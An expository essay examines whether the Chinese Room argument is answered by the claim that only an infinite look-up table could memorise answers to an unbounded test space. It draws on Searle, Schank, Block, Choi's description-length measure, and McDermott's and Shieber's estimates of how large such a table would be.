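# Whether the Chinese Room argument is answered by tests that only an infinite look-up table could memorise

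## The Chinese Room, look-up tables and the meanings of understanding

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His written answers to Chinese questions look like a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

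One reply to the Chinese Room argument is that a tester can ask endlessly many different questions, and a finite machine has no room to store an answer to each. According to this reply, a machine that keeps answering correctly must be using something more general than stored answers, and a machine that has grasped something general understands. This reply is hard to judge without knowing what Searle put in the room's rule book and what he meant by "understand", and people who write about the argument disagree about both.

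Much of the dispute concerns a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. He suggested that we should count a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in written conversation. The test is behavioural, meaning that the tester looks only at the computer's outputs in response to inputs. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, arguing against Searle in Scientific American (1990), granted that the test was purely behavioural but still thought it very demanding.

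### The Yale programs

Searle's first target was a group at Yale under the computer scientist Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about short stories. Readers can often infer what a story leaves out. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader will say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say whether he did.

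Schank proposed that a machine could fill such gaps using a script, a stored outline of how a familiar kind of event normally goes. The restaurant script in Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene is a chain of basic actions, and each action sets up the conditions for the next. Suppose that in a story John walks into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. His entrance matches the first action of the first scene, his order matches the end of the second, and the tasteless hamburger matches the end of the third. The finished representation holds the whole script, including things the story left out, such as John's sitting down. The yelling isn't in the restaurant script, so it calls up a smaller script for complaints. Scripts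 also branch to cover variations such as cafeterias, where customers pick up their own food. The program must also control when a script applies, so that a sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant doesn't trigger the restaurant script.

This is a modest piece of machinery, but it does infer. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, wrote that their program SAM could use scripts "to understand", and it was this sort of claim that Searle went after. He called the general position strong AI: a computer with the right program literally understands, and its program explains how people do. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. (He also added, in a note, that he wasn't saying Schank himself held the strong view.)

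### The room and the premises

Searle proposed to test the theory by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked that way. He imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot tell from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first, and a third, with more rules that tell him which shapes to hand back in response to those he receives. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. Each part of the room therefore corresponds to a part of the Yale set-up.

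Searle then imagines a room that performs far better than any program at Yale. The programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also send in stories in English, and he answers questions about them in the ordinary way. His answers look equally good in both languages, but he knows what the English stories are about, while in Chinese he is only matching shapes. Searle argues that if he doesn't understand Chinese by running the program, neither does a computer, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

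The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the argument in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. Many critics accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese and look for the understanding elsewhere, for instance in the whole system of man, rules and paper.

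Searle later put a more general argument into premises, in a book of 1984 and again in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). In slightly plainer words than his:

1. Programs are syntactic: they are rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Human minds have semantic contents: thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

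The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the room is meant to support. The words "by themselves" also matter, because Searle accepted that machines can think. He held that brains are machines and that something built of other materials might also think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He objected to the idea that the program alone determines whether a machine thinks.

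One objection to the premises is that a running computer is more than syntax. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is plausibly the move from the recipe on paper to the baking. Searle held that any causal powers beyond the formal steps belong to the particular hardware, which strong AI had declared irrelevant. I think the parody weakens the four-line argument somewhat, but it does not show that the man in the room understands Chinese.

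### Tables and procedures

A rule book could contain two quite different things, and addition illustrates the difference. One is a look-up table, which stores a separate answer for each possible input and does no other computation. An example is a printed table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. To find 47 + 85, a reader goes to row 47 and column 85 and reads off 132. The table has 10,000 cells, and somebody had to fill in each of them beforehand.

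Children learn to add by carrying. They add the right-hand digits, 7 and 5, to get 12, then write 2 and carry 1. Next they add 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13, and write that in front of the 2. The answer is again 132, but no one had to write it in the book. Carrying is a general procedure, a finite set of rules that produces correct answers to inputs it does not list.

The two books give the same answer to every one of these sums, but longer numbers need a much larger table. Each extra digit multiplies its size by a hundred, so three-digit numbers need a million cells and, by the count in Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, ten-digit numbers need 10<sup>20</sup>. The carrying rule takes more steps and more scratch paper for longer numbers, but its instructions stay the same.

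Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at Toronto, writes out full instructions for a person who has never learned to add, and they begin with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums. A procedure can therefore contain stored answers without being a look-up table in the relevant sense, which depends on whether the store has to grow with the number of questions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) bases its definition on this distinction, using description length, the number of bits needed to specify a system's program and stored data. In Choi's terms, a system memorises if its description length grows with the number of different outputs it can give, and "knows" if its description length stays fixed while the outputs increase without limit. Choi excludes working memory, such as scratch paper, from the total.

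A look-up table could in principle cover conversation too, with the whole exchange so far as the input and a sensible next remark as the entry. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a system, now often called Blockhead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes systems of this kind as "unproductive" because they give back only what somebody has already put in.

### What is in Searle's rule book

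Many readers think the man in the room is using a look-up table. *Representation in large language models* describes Searle's man and Block's machine in a footnote as two famous look-up tables. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) refers to "Searle's lookup table" and notes that it would grow exponentially with the length of the queries. It calls the scenario impossible because no human mind could work through the table fast enough to satisfy the person outside.

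Searle's own description suggests the picture of a look-up table. The 1990 article gives the man a rule book "for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols", and its sample rule is to take a squiggle from one basket and put it next to a squoggle from another. As Levesque complains, Searle tells us very little about the book.

Still, what Searle does say suggests that he did not have only a look-up table in mind. The first program in his 1980 paper comes from Yale, and it uses a script to work out whether a man ate his hamburger rather than finding the answer in a list. Searle says that nothing depends on the details of that program, and that the same argument would apply to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which means any simulation that a computer could run. He writes of himself in the room, "I can have any formal program you like, but I still understand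 nothing." Near the end he says that a system could match a native speaker's answers and still not understand Chinese "regardless of how it was programmed". When he describes the room as his critics saw it, the man has a ledger of rules, banks of Chinese symbols, and a lot of scratch paper and pencils for doing calculations, which he would have little use for if he only looked up answers.

The 1990 article is just as broad. In it, Searle says his argument "applies to any computational system", including networks modelled on the brain. His example of a rule from Turing's theory of computers is an instruction to print a 0 on a tape, move one square to the left and erase a 1, which is a single step in a computation rather than an answer to a question.

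*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes the Chinese Room's rule book as an effective method, that is, an algorithm. French (2000), in *The Chinese Room*, notes that the man need not match strings directly against a table and may use a look-up program of any complexity. A few pages later, though, French objects that the explicit rules would take up "essentially an infinite amount of space". That objection fits a list much better than a set of rules, since the rule for carrying in addition fits on a page and handles infinitely many sums.

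The rule book could contain either a look-up table or a procedure, and Searle meant his argument to cover both. Proving that the book can't contain a table would show which kind of program the man is running, which is worth knowing, but it wouldn't by itself answer Searle's argument.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

The other source of trouble is the word "understand". In its least demanding sense, to understand a subject is to be able to answer questions about it correctly across its whole range. This is competence, which behavioural tests measure directly. According to Searle, his opponents used the Turing test in this way, holding that if an expert can't tell a computer's performance from that of a person who has some ability, such as adding or understanding Chinese, then the computer has the ability too. Choi's "knowing" adds a condition about description length, so it is already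 partly a claim about what is inside the system.

A second sense of "understanding" concerns how a system gets its answers. Schank used the word in something like this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in a story. Understanding in this sense depends on the right internal organisation, which can differ between two systems that give identical answers, as it does between the printed table and the carrying rule. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) makes the same distinction in discussing the older literature. It treats Turing's test as a probe of behavioural success, and separates this from whether a system has a compact internal organisation that it can reuse across tasks.

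Searle required something different, which he called intentionality. This is the feature of beliefs, desires and similar states by which they are about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. It has no special connection with intending. A printed sentence can also be about the weather, but only because people read it that way. A belief is about the weather without anyone having to interpret it, and philosophers call this original intentionality. In Searle's view, a computer has none. If someone types in "2 plus 2 equals", it will type out "4" without knowing that "4" means 4. He held that any meaning the symbols have is in the minds of the people who program and use the machine.

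Searle's example of a desk adding machine shows how much these senses can differ. He grants that the machine has "calculating capacities", so it is competent at sums, but he denies that it has any intentionality. Levesque, by contrast, thinks that a person who memorises the carrying procedure and follows it really is adding, even if that person has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the marks stand for numbers. For Levesque, the right organisation is enough for knowing how to add. Searle could accept every step of this description and still ask what the marks mean to the person writing them.

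This last sense of understanding involves consciousness. By 2010 Searle was describing the room as proof that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift. It adds that people who reject the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Searle ties the two closely together, which makes his standard for understanding much harder to meet than Schank's.

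In these terms, the reply about memorising starts from competence. The test space, meaning all the questions or sequences of questions that a tester might put, is infinite, so a finite machine that can answer correctly throughout it can't be a look-up table. It must therefore contain a general procedure and so, according to the reply, it understands. If "understands" means only competence, the conclusion just repeats the premise. If it refers to organisation, a defender of the reply needs to say how much organisation a general procedure involves, and how a tester who asks only finitely many questions could find out that the machine has one. If it refers to original intentionality, the conclusion directly contradicts Searle and needs a further argument.

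Choi (2026) argues that a finite rule book able to handle arbitrary arithmetic in Chinese must contain an algorithm. Choi then rejects Searle's third premise for any domain in which one can specify what a correct answer is, but sets consciousness aside as a separate question. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) retells the thought experiment and concludes that we could answer infinitely many questions in the room without understanding a single word. Both accept that the room could give unlimited correct answers, but they disagree about whether it would still lack anything.

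## The argument from an infinite space of tests

The idea that no machine could hold a separate response for every occasion is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like human beings, and he offered two tests for telling them apart from real people. The first was conversation. He thought a machine could never reply sensibly to whatever anyone said in front of it, as even the dullest people can, though it might cry out in pain when touched in one place and ask what we wanted when touched in another. The second test was breadth. A machine might do some tasks better than we do, as a clock measures time better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was a machine.

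Descartes wrote that reason is "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need "a particular arrangement for each particular action". A machine that could handle everything that happens in life would therefore need more arrangements than anyone could build into it. Descartes called this "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes.

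Descartes's argument requires only that there be too many occasions for a machine to have a separate arrangement for each, not infinitely many. He also assumed that a machine has only separate arrangements, so he never considered a mechanism that follows a general procedure, such as carrying in addition. He concluded that people have a soul that matter could not produce. The modern reply to Searle keeps Descartes's contrast between one universal instrument and many separate arrangements, but reverses the inference. If a machine does answer everything, it can't be working by separate arrangements, so it must have something closer to what Descartes called reason.

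### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the modern argument goes like this:

1. The test space is infinite: there is no end to the questions a tester might put.
2. Each question needs its own correct answer, so a look-up table needs a separate entry for each question.
3. Any physical system is finite, so it has room for only finitely many entries.
4. So a system that would answer every question correctly is not a look-up table.
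5. So it contains a general procedure.
6. So it understands.

The space of tests is infinite if questions can be of any length. A tester could, for example, ask "What is *n* + 1?" for any whole number *n*. But if questions have a maximum length and use a fixed set of characters, the number of possible questions is finite, even if it is very large.

Different questions often have the same answer. For example, 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 are both 24, and the 81 products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 include only 36 different numbers. There are infinitely many questions of the form "Is *n* even?" but only two answers. A look-up table still needs an entry for each question, so it would have to be infinite. But a system that isn't a look-up table may need very little, since it can answer all of these questions by checking the last digit of *n*.

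The conclusion in step 4 is about what a system *would* do, but a tester can only ask finitely many questions. The tester still has to infer from a finite number of good answers that the rest would be good too, and the six steps include no method for making that inference.

### Choi's version

Kang-Sin Choi's April 2026 paper, which defines intelligence in terms of description length, contains a detailed version of the argument. Its Proposition 1 applies the argument to Searle's room, using arithmetic as the example. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, for sums and products of whatever numbers they like, and the room always answers correctly. There are infinitely many such questions and the rule book is finite, so the book can't be a list of answers. It must contain an algorithm for arithmetic, whether or not the man following it knows that the marks stand for numbers. Choi says the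 proposition assumes only that the system's description length is finite, which is true of any physical system, whether described in terms of neurons, synapses or atoms.

Arithmetic suits the argument because nobody disputes what counts as a correct answer, whereas the correct reply to a conversational question such as "How are you feeling about the move?" is much harder to identify.

Choi then defines a quantity called intelligence density:

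intelligence density = log<sub>2</sub> *N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and *C* is its description length in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Choi makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The outputs are independent if having the first as input barely shortens the shortest program for the second. This condition excludes systems that produce endless output from a very short program. A pseudo-random number generator can produce numbers forever, but each one follows from the last by a fixed rule, so Choi counts the whole sequence as a single independent output.

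When a system "knows" a domain, in Choi's sense, *C* stays fixed as the domain gets larger, so the system's intelligence density grows without bound. In a look-up table, *C* grows in proportion to the number of entries, and the density falls towards zero.

Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 has 81 entries at about 7 bits each, or 567 bits in total. (With the zeros included, it would have 100 entries and take about 700 bits.) Long multiplication uses this table along with rules for splitting numbers into digits, carrying and adding up, which Choi estimates at about 100 bits. The whole algorithm takes about 667 bits, or 800 with the zeros, and works for numbers of any length. There are about 10<sup>2*n*</sup> pairs of *n*-digit numbers, the logarithm of which is about 6.6*n*, so the algorithm's density is about 6.6*n*/667. The table below compares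 it with a look-up table that stores every product separately.

| Numbers multiplied | Pairs of numbers | log<sub>2</sub> of pairs | Density of a look-up table | Density of long multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 81 | 6.3 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 1 to 99 | 9,801 | 13.3 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10 digits | about 10<sup>20</sup> | 66 | about 10<sup>−20</sup> | 0.1 |
| 100 digits | about 10<sup>200</sup> | 664 | about 10<sup>−200</sup> | 1.0 |

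The look-up table is slightly more efficient for single-digit sums, which don't need the rules for carrying. It is far less efficient for two-digit sums, because 9,720 of its 9,801 entries are redundant. The 81-entry table and the rules for carrying can produce them all.

More surprisingly, Choi says that under this definition a hardware adder computes addition but doesn't know it. An *n*-bit adder is a circuit that adds any two numbers of up to *n* binary digits. A textbook design uses five logic gates for each digit, so a 32-bit adder can handle about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of numbers with 160 gates, without storing any sums. But adding longer numbers requires a bigger circuit, so *C* and the logarithm of *N* both grow in step with *n*, and the density levels off instead of growing. Choi compares the series of ever larger adders to a series of growing look-up tables, though he grants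 that the adders are vastly more economical.

A small change would turn the adder into something that knows addition. The new device has the circuitry for one digit and a memory cell to hold the carry, and it receives the two numbers one digit at a time from the right. Unlike the original adder, it reuses the same circuitry for every digit, so it can add numbers of any length without getting bigger. Choi calls iteration "the minimal computational requirement for knowing".

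Intelligence density has some problems as a measure of what we ordinarily call intelligence. A machine that types back whatever anyone types in has a tiny program, and its outputs are as independent of each other as its inputs are, so its density grows faster than that of long multiplication. Choi treats correctness as a separate matter, and could say that the machine knows only how to copy. That seems fair, but copying and multiplying would then both count equally as knowing a domain.

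Choi himself points out that outputs may be only partly independent, since every product of two 100-digit numbers is in a sense a recombination of about a hundred basic facts. If independence is measured by degrees, he says, the density of a fixed algorithm stays roughly constant instead of growing without bound. The density of the look-up table still falls to zero, so the contrast remains but is weaker.

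Another difficulty is what to count as description length. "The product of every pair of numbers below a million" is a complete description of a table with about a trillion entries. If *C* meant the length of the shortest possible description, this table would be nearly as compact as the algorithm. Choi avoids the problem by counting the bits that a digital system stores. But then *C* depends on how the system was built, and a tester who sees only the answers can't measure it.

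### Related replies

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997), Dowe and Hajek had already proposed using compactness to deal with look-up tables. As Legg and Hutter describe the proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a system taking Turing's test must also have a compressed representation of the subject on which it is being tested, which rules out look-up tables. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) interprets the proposal as a demand for inductive learning, and adds that if two programs give the same results, the more compressed one counts as more intelligent.

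Dowe and Hajek make compactness an extra condition, whereas the argument from infinity is meant to show compactness from the answers alone. The title of their 1998 version calls the extension "non-behavioural". Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, so a look-up table and a compact program with the same results would score the same. Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das (2011) later warned against a naive view of "intelligence as compression" and wanted a better account of how, why and where intelligence needs compression.

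A more closely related argument relies on the room or table being impossible to build, rather than infinite. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* calls the room impossible because the man would be too slow, and adds that answers that came much too quickly would also spoil the illusion that somebody inside speaks Chinese. In a June 2026 post, *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta says that even a civilisation with the resources of a whole galaxy could not build a true look-up table. He is responding to Erik Hoel's argument about consciousness in language models, rather than to Searle, and he infers that anything that could be built to do the table's job would not really be a table and must be conscious.

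People who argue this way online sometimes add an explanation of why Searle's story is persuasive. They say our idea of understanding formed in a world where nobody could ever meet an infinite look-up table, so our intuitions go wrong when we try to imagine one. This may be true of look-up tables, but it is a weaker objection to Searle, who let the man in the room follow any program.

### Questions that a person would decline

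Suppose a tester asks the room to multiply two numbers of a million digits each. Reading the question aloud at two digits a second would take more than eleven days. Long multiplication would involve about a trillion single-digit products, which would take more than 30,000 years at one a second. A native speaker of Chinese would refuse. Searle's room only has to be indistinguishable from a native speaker, so it can refuse too. Giving the correct product would show that it was not a native speaker.

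The rule book can handle questions like this without arithmetic, using a rule that if a question is longer than, say, ten thousand characters, the man should hand out a note complaining that it is too long. That rule covers infinitely many questions. Only finitely many questions are ten thousand characters or shorter, so a table could in principle have an entry for each. For conversations that would otherwise go on for ever, a second rule can have the man hand out a note after a certain number of exchanges saying that he is tired, and then stop, as a person would. With a finite table and a couple of rules, the room can therefore pass for human across an infinite test space.

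This seems to me a serious problem for the argument, because it undermines the claim that each question needs its own answer. If the standard is what a person would say, the same refusal can serve as the answer to all but finitely many questions.

Defenders of the argument can insist on right answers instead of humanlike ones, as Choi in effect does by choosing arithmetic. But native speakers of Chinese would then fail the test, and nobody concludes from their trouble with million-digit numbers that they don't understand Chinese. We would also learn less about the room's other abilities from the stricter test. A room that passes must contain a procedure for multiplying and enough Chinese to recognise a request for a product, but everything else it says could still come from a list.

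### Finite paper and finite lives

A room with finite paper can give correct products only up to some size, and so can a person with a finite life. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers, written out in full, fills about *n* rows of *n* digits. Other methods use less space, but no method can multiply numbers of every length with a fixed amount of memory. (The one-digit adder needs only one memory cell because addition never requires it to store more than a carry.)

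This is a problem for the argument, which rules out look-up tables on the grounds that physical systems are finite. Taken strictly, the same finiteness means that no physical system can answer every question correctly. So no physical system that passes the infinite test is a look-up table, but only because no physical system passes. For the same reason, it is also true that every physical system that passes is a look-up table.

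Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) generously allows that two people might exchange up to 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one had enough evidence to conclude that the other was conscious. With any such limit, a table of every possible conversation is finite. It would not fit inside the observable universe, but it exists as a mathematical object, so an appeal to infinity alone can't rule it out. Aaronson's own objection is to how fast the table grows as conversations get longer. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) calls passing the Turing test "a trivial computational problem", and argues that the practical difficulty of passing it reveals more about the computational nature of the human mind than about the challenge of artificial intelligence.

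Choi replies that working memory is external to the program. Someone who has learned the multiplication table can work out 743 × 862 with pencil and paper, and longer numbers require more paper but no new rules. On this view, a system can multiply any two numbers if it would get the right answer given enough paper and time. Computer scientists normally talk about algorithms this way, and it is natural to talk about people this way too. We say that a child has learned addition even though some numbers are too long for her to add in her lifetime.

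This may seem too generous, since if scratch paper is external to the system, a look-up table might be too. The best answer is probably that the paper starts out blank and so contains no information about products, whereas a printed table contains all the answers that somebody put there. Choi says he would be proved wrong by a form of intelligence whose working memory could not, even in principle, be outside the system.

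I think the reply works, but it changes what the argument is about. The argument now concerns a program with an unlimited supply of paper, which would pass the infinite test but which no tester will ever meet. Any actual room has a finite amount of paper, so, much like the 32-bit adder, it can only handle numbers up to some limit.

The same tension appears in Choi's account of large language models. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and he acknowledges that a model with a fixed window is "strictly speaking, a very large fixed function". That would seem to put it with the adder, which computes without knowing. Choi nevertheless classes language models as knowing, because the number of possible sentences keeps growing with their length. But the window limits that length. Elsewhere he treats a model as a single step applied repeatedly to a growing scratchpad,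 which amounts to giving it unlimited paper.

### Systems that are part table and part rules

Suppose we accept the idealisation and agree that a system which passes is not a look-up table. The next step in the argument is that the system must contain a general procedure. The counting shows that if a finite system covers infinitely many questions, at least one of its rules must deal with infinitely many of them. That rule might be long multiplication, but it might also be a rule for replying that a question is too long.

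McDermott (2013) discusses the claim that a trivial program could pass the Turing test by looking up its remarks in a gigantic table. He insists that such a table be exhaustive, and not "based on some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This rule is sensible for discussing a pure look-up table, but it creates a problem for the argument from infinity, because ruling out an exhaustive table does not rule out the tricks.

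A legitimate method can also combine tables and rules, as ordinary addition does. Another rule book might list the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. Its instructions would be to split longer numbers into blocks of three digits, look up each pair of blocks and carry between them. Nearly all of this book is a table, yet it works for numbers of any length and needs only about a third as many steps as adding digit by digit. A book for blocks of six digits would be faster still, but would need a trillion entries. Chess programs make a similar trade-off when they look up stored results for endings with few pieces and calculate the rest of the game.

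All of these books for addition meet Choi's criterion, since none of them has to grow as the numbers get longer. But they differ greatly in how much they store and how much they leave to be calculated. So a system can contain a general procedure and still have memorised nearly all the answers it gives in practice.

A room might multiply by the school method, take its small talk from a list of stock remarks and decline to answer anything else. Choi's response to crude mixtures of this kind is that a tester can combine subjects freely. A table of only sums can't answer a question about products, and a list of geographical facts won't help with multiplying the populations of two towns in an imaginary country. Someone who understands the questions can answer such combinations without having stored them in advance.

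Testing combinations of subjects is a good way to catch a badly made mixture. The builders could respond by adding more rules for combining subjects, and the rules might eventually become so general that it would be odd to keep calling them tricks. How general they would have to be depends on which combinations testers try and how often a real person would also say he didn't know.

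## How large a table a finite conversation would need

Every real test has a finite number of questions. If no test lasts longer than an hour, a finite table could hold a reply for every possible hour of conversation and so pass them all. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle store a response to every input it might receive. They considered this an objection to Turing's test, because such a machine would pass without doing what we ordinarily call thinking.

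### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine in detail. It starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are finitely many of these, because English has finitely many words and typists have a limited speed. The programmers keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the tester types "Let's see you talk nonsense". Block supposes that a large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all these conversations. To make the replies convincing, the team would need a particular person in mind, and he suggests his Aunt Bertha.

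The machine works only by matching strings. The tester types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The tester types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

Block also describes a version that stores a tree instead of a list. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening sentence, then one reply to each thing the tester might say next, and so on. The tree branches only where the tester speaks, and it stores an opening shared by many conversations only once. Block thought it obvious that neither version would be intelligent, but some of his critics disagree.

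A convincing table would have to store, with each reply, a list of the times at which to type its characters. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so testers could identify a machine that answered both at the same speed. The testers also must not compare transcripts, because the table gives the same reply, word for word, whenever two of them say the same things. Recent news is less of a problem, because the programmers can simulate someone who, like Robinson Crusoe, has heard none for twenty-five years.

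Block thought the same method could control a whole robot, because an intelligent being's senses might pass on only a limited amount of detail. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain grids of black and white dots, so that in any given period there are only finitely many sequences of pictures they could see. The numbers grow even faster than with words. A single grid of 100 by 100 dots has about 10<sup>3,010</sup> possible patterns.

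### Putting a limit on the conversation

One objection is that Block's machine depends on a time limit that the programmers know in advance, while a tester could decide at random when to stop. Block replies that people have a limit too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred.

Block's opponent can answer that a person given endless life and memory would go on talking sensibly, while the machine would still run out of tape. We make the same idealisation when we say that long multiplication works for every number, which assumes unlimited paper. Block accepts the idealisation but says that it undermines his opponent's case. To say what a person would do with unlimited memory, we have to distinguish the part of the mind that handles language from memory, boredom and so on, and someone with a purely behavioural account of intelligence isn't entitled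 to make that distinction.

Aaronson uses a finite limit for a different purpose in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could reach by following fixed rules. Because Aaronson caps a conversation at 10<sup>20</sup> bits, his table is finite, and a computer program could in principle do whatever the table does. He concludes that if something prevents computers from passing Turing's test, it can't be that the task is uncomputable. He leaves open whether a program could pass the test efficiently.

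Aaronson supports the cap with a cosmological limit of roughly 10<sup>122</sup> bits on any process that anyone could observe, as well as a guess about human patience. Even at 10<sup>20</sup> bits, though, the number of possible histories has about thirty billion billion digits.

*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, which also relies on a finite table, adds that the table has to store replies to whole conversations, not just to sentences, because a tester can ask, "Do you remember what my first question was?" The table is so large because of this requirement.

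### Counting the entries

Block gives a rough count. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10<sup>1,500</sup> possible conversations. If the machine speaks half the sentences, only the tester's fifty create new branches, so the tree needs only 10<sup>750</sup> paths. Both numbers are much larger than the number of particles in the universe.

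McDermott's count is more careful, and it allows for testers who don't make sense. He limits each remark to 500 characters. Each character can be one of 94 visible characters or a space, so there are 95<sup>500</sup>, or about 7.3 × 10<sup>988</sup>, possible remarks, nearly all of them gibberish. He reduces this number by requiring the tester to use mostly the 10,000 most common words and limiting each remark to at most 85 words, 40 characters of names and other new words, and ten punctuation marks. That leaves about 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> remarks.

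McDermott compares this with the number of Planck volumes in the observable universe, which is about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup>. A Planck volume is a cube about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across. Physicists think that trying to store information on a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The table would therefore have to fit some 10<sup>182</sup> entries into each cube just to store the replies to the tester's opening remark. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, possible remarks outnumber Planck volumes once they reach 47 words.

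McDermott puts the size of a table for about fifty exchanges at 10<sup>17,500</sup>. But fifty remarks with 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possibilities each give about 10<sup>18,376</sup> combinations, so the table would be about 10<sup>876</sup> times larger than he says, which makes no difference to his argument.

All the difficulty lies in storing a reply at every position in the table, since the machine would need very little memory to keep its place. McDermott notes that the label for a position needs only as many bits as the logarithm of the number of positions. For 10<sup>18,376</sup> positions, that is about 61,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes.

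### The longest test a table could pass

Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked how long a test a table could pass if it used all the storage in the universe. His 2007 estimate deliberately used a generous figure of 10<sup>200</sup> bits for that storage, and found that a table of that size would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refined the calculation.

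Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, because readers can largely predict each letter from the ones before it. At five characters to a word, speech at 200 words a minute therefore carries 16.7 bits a second. After *t* seconds, someone might have said any of about 2<sup>16.7*t*</sup> different things. A table needs a separate entry of at least one bit for each.

Now suppose the store is a sphere with a radius of *r* light-seconds, and let *α* be the number of bits that fit in a sphere with a radius of one light-second. The larger sphere holds *αr*<sup>3</sup> bits. The table is full when 2<sup>16.7*t*</sup> = *αr*<sup>3</sup>, so the longest test it can pass is

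*t* = log<sub>2</sub>(*αr*<sup>3</sup>) / 16.7 seconds.

At one bit per Planck volume, *α* is about 4.8 × 10<sup>131</sup>. Shieber estimates the radius of the universe from its age as 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> light-seconds, or about 6.9 billion light-years. The store then holds about 4.9 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is 610, and dividing by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds.

A store of that size would be useless in a conversation, since a signal from its edge would take nearly seven billion years to arrive. In a test of 36.5 seconds, nothing more than 36.5 light-seconds away can affect the answers. But a sphere with that radius can hold only a table large enough for a test of 27.2 seconds, which shrinks the usable sphere again. Repeating the calculation gives a limit of 27.1 seconds, which does not depend on the size of the universe. If signals have to travel out to the store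 and back, the limit is 26.9 seconds, and with a hundred such round trips it is 25.7 seconds.

| Store | Storage density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the radius of the universe, ignoring signal time | 1 bit per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| The universe, ignoring signal time | 1 bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Everything a signal could arrive from during the test | 1 bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
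| About the size of the Earth | 1 bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 1 bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 1 terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

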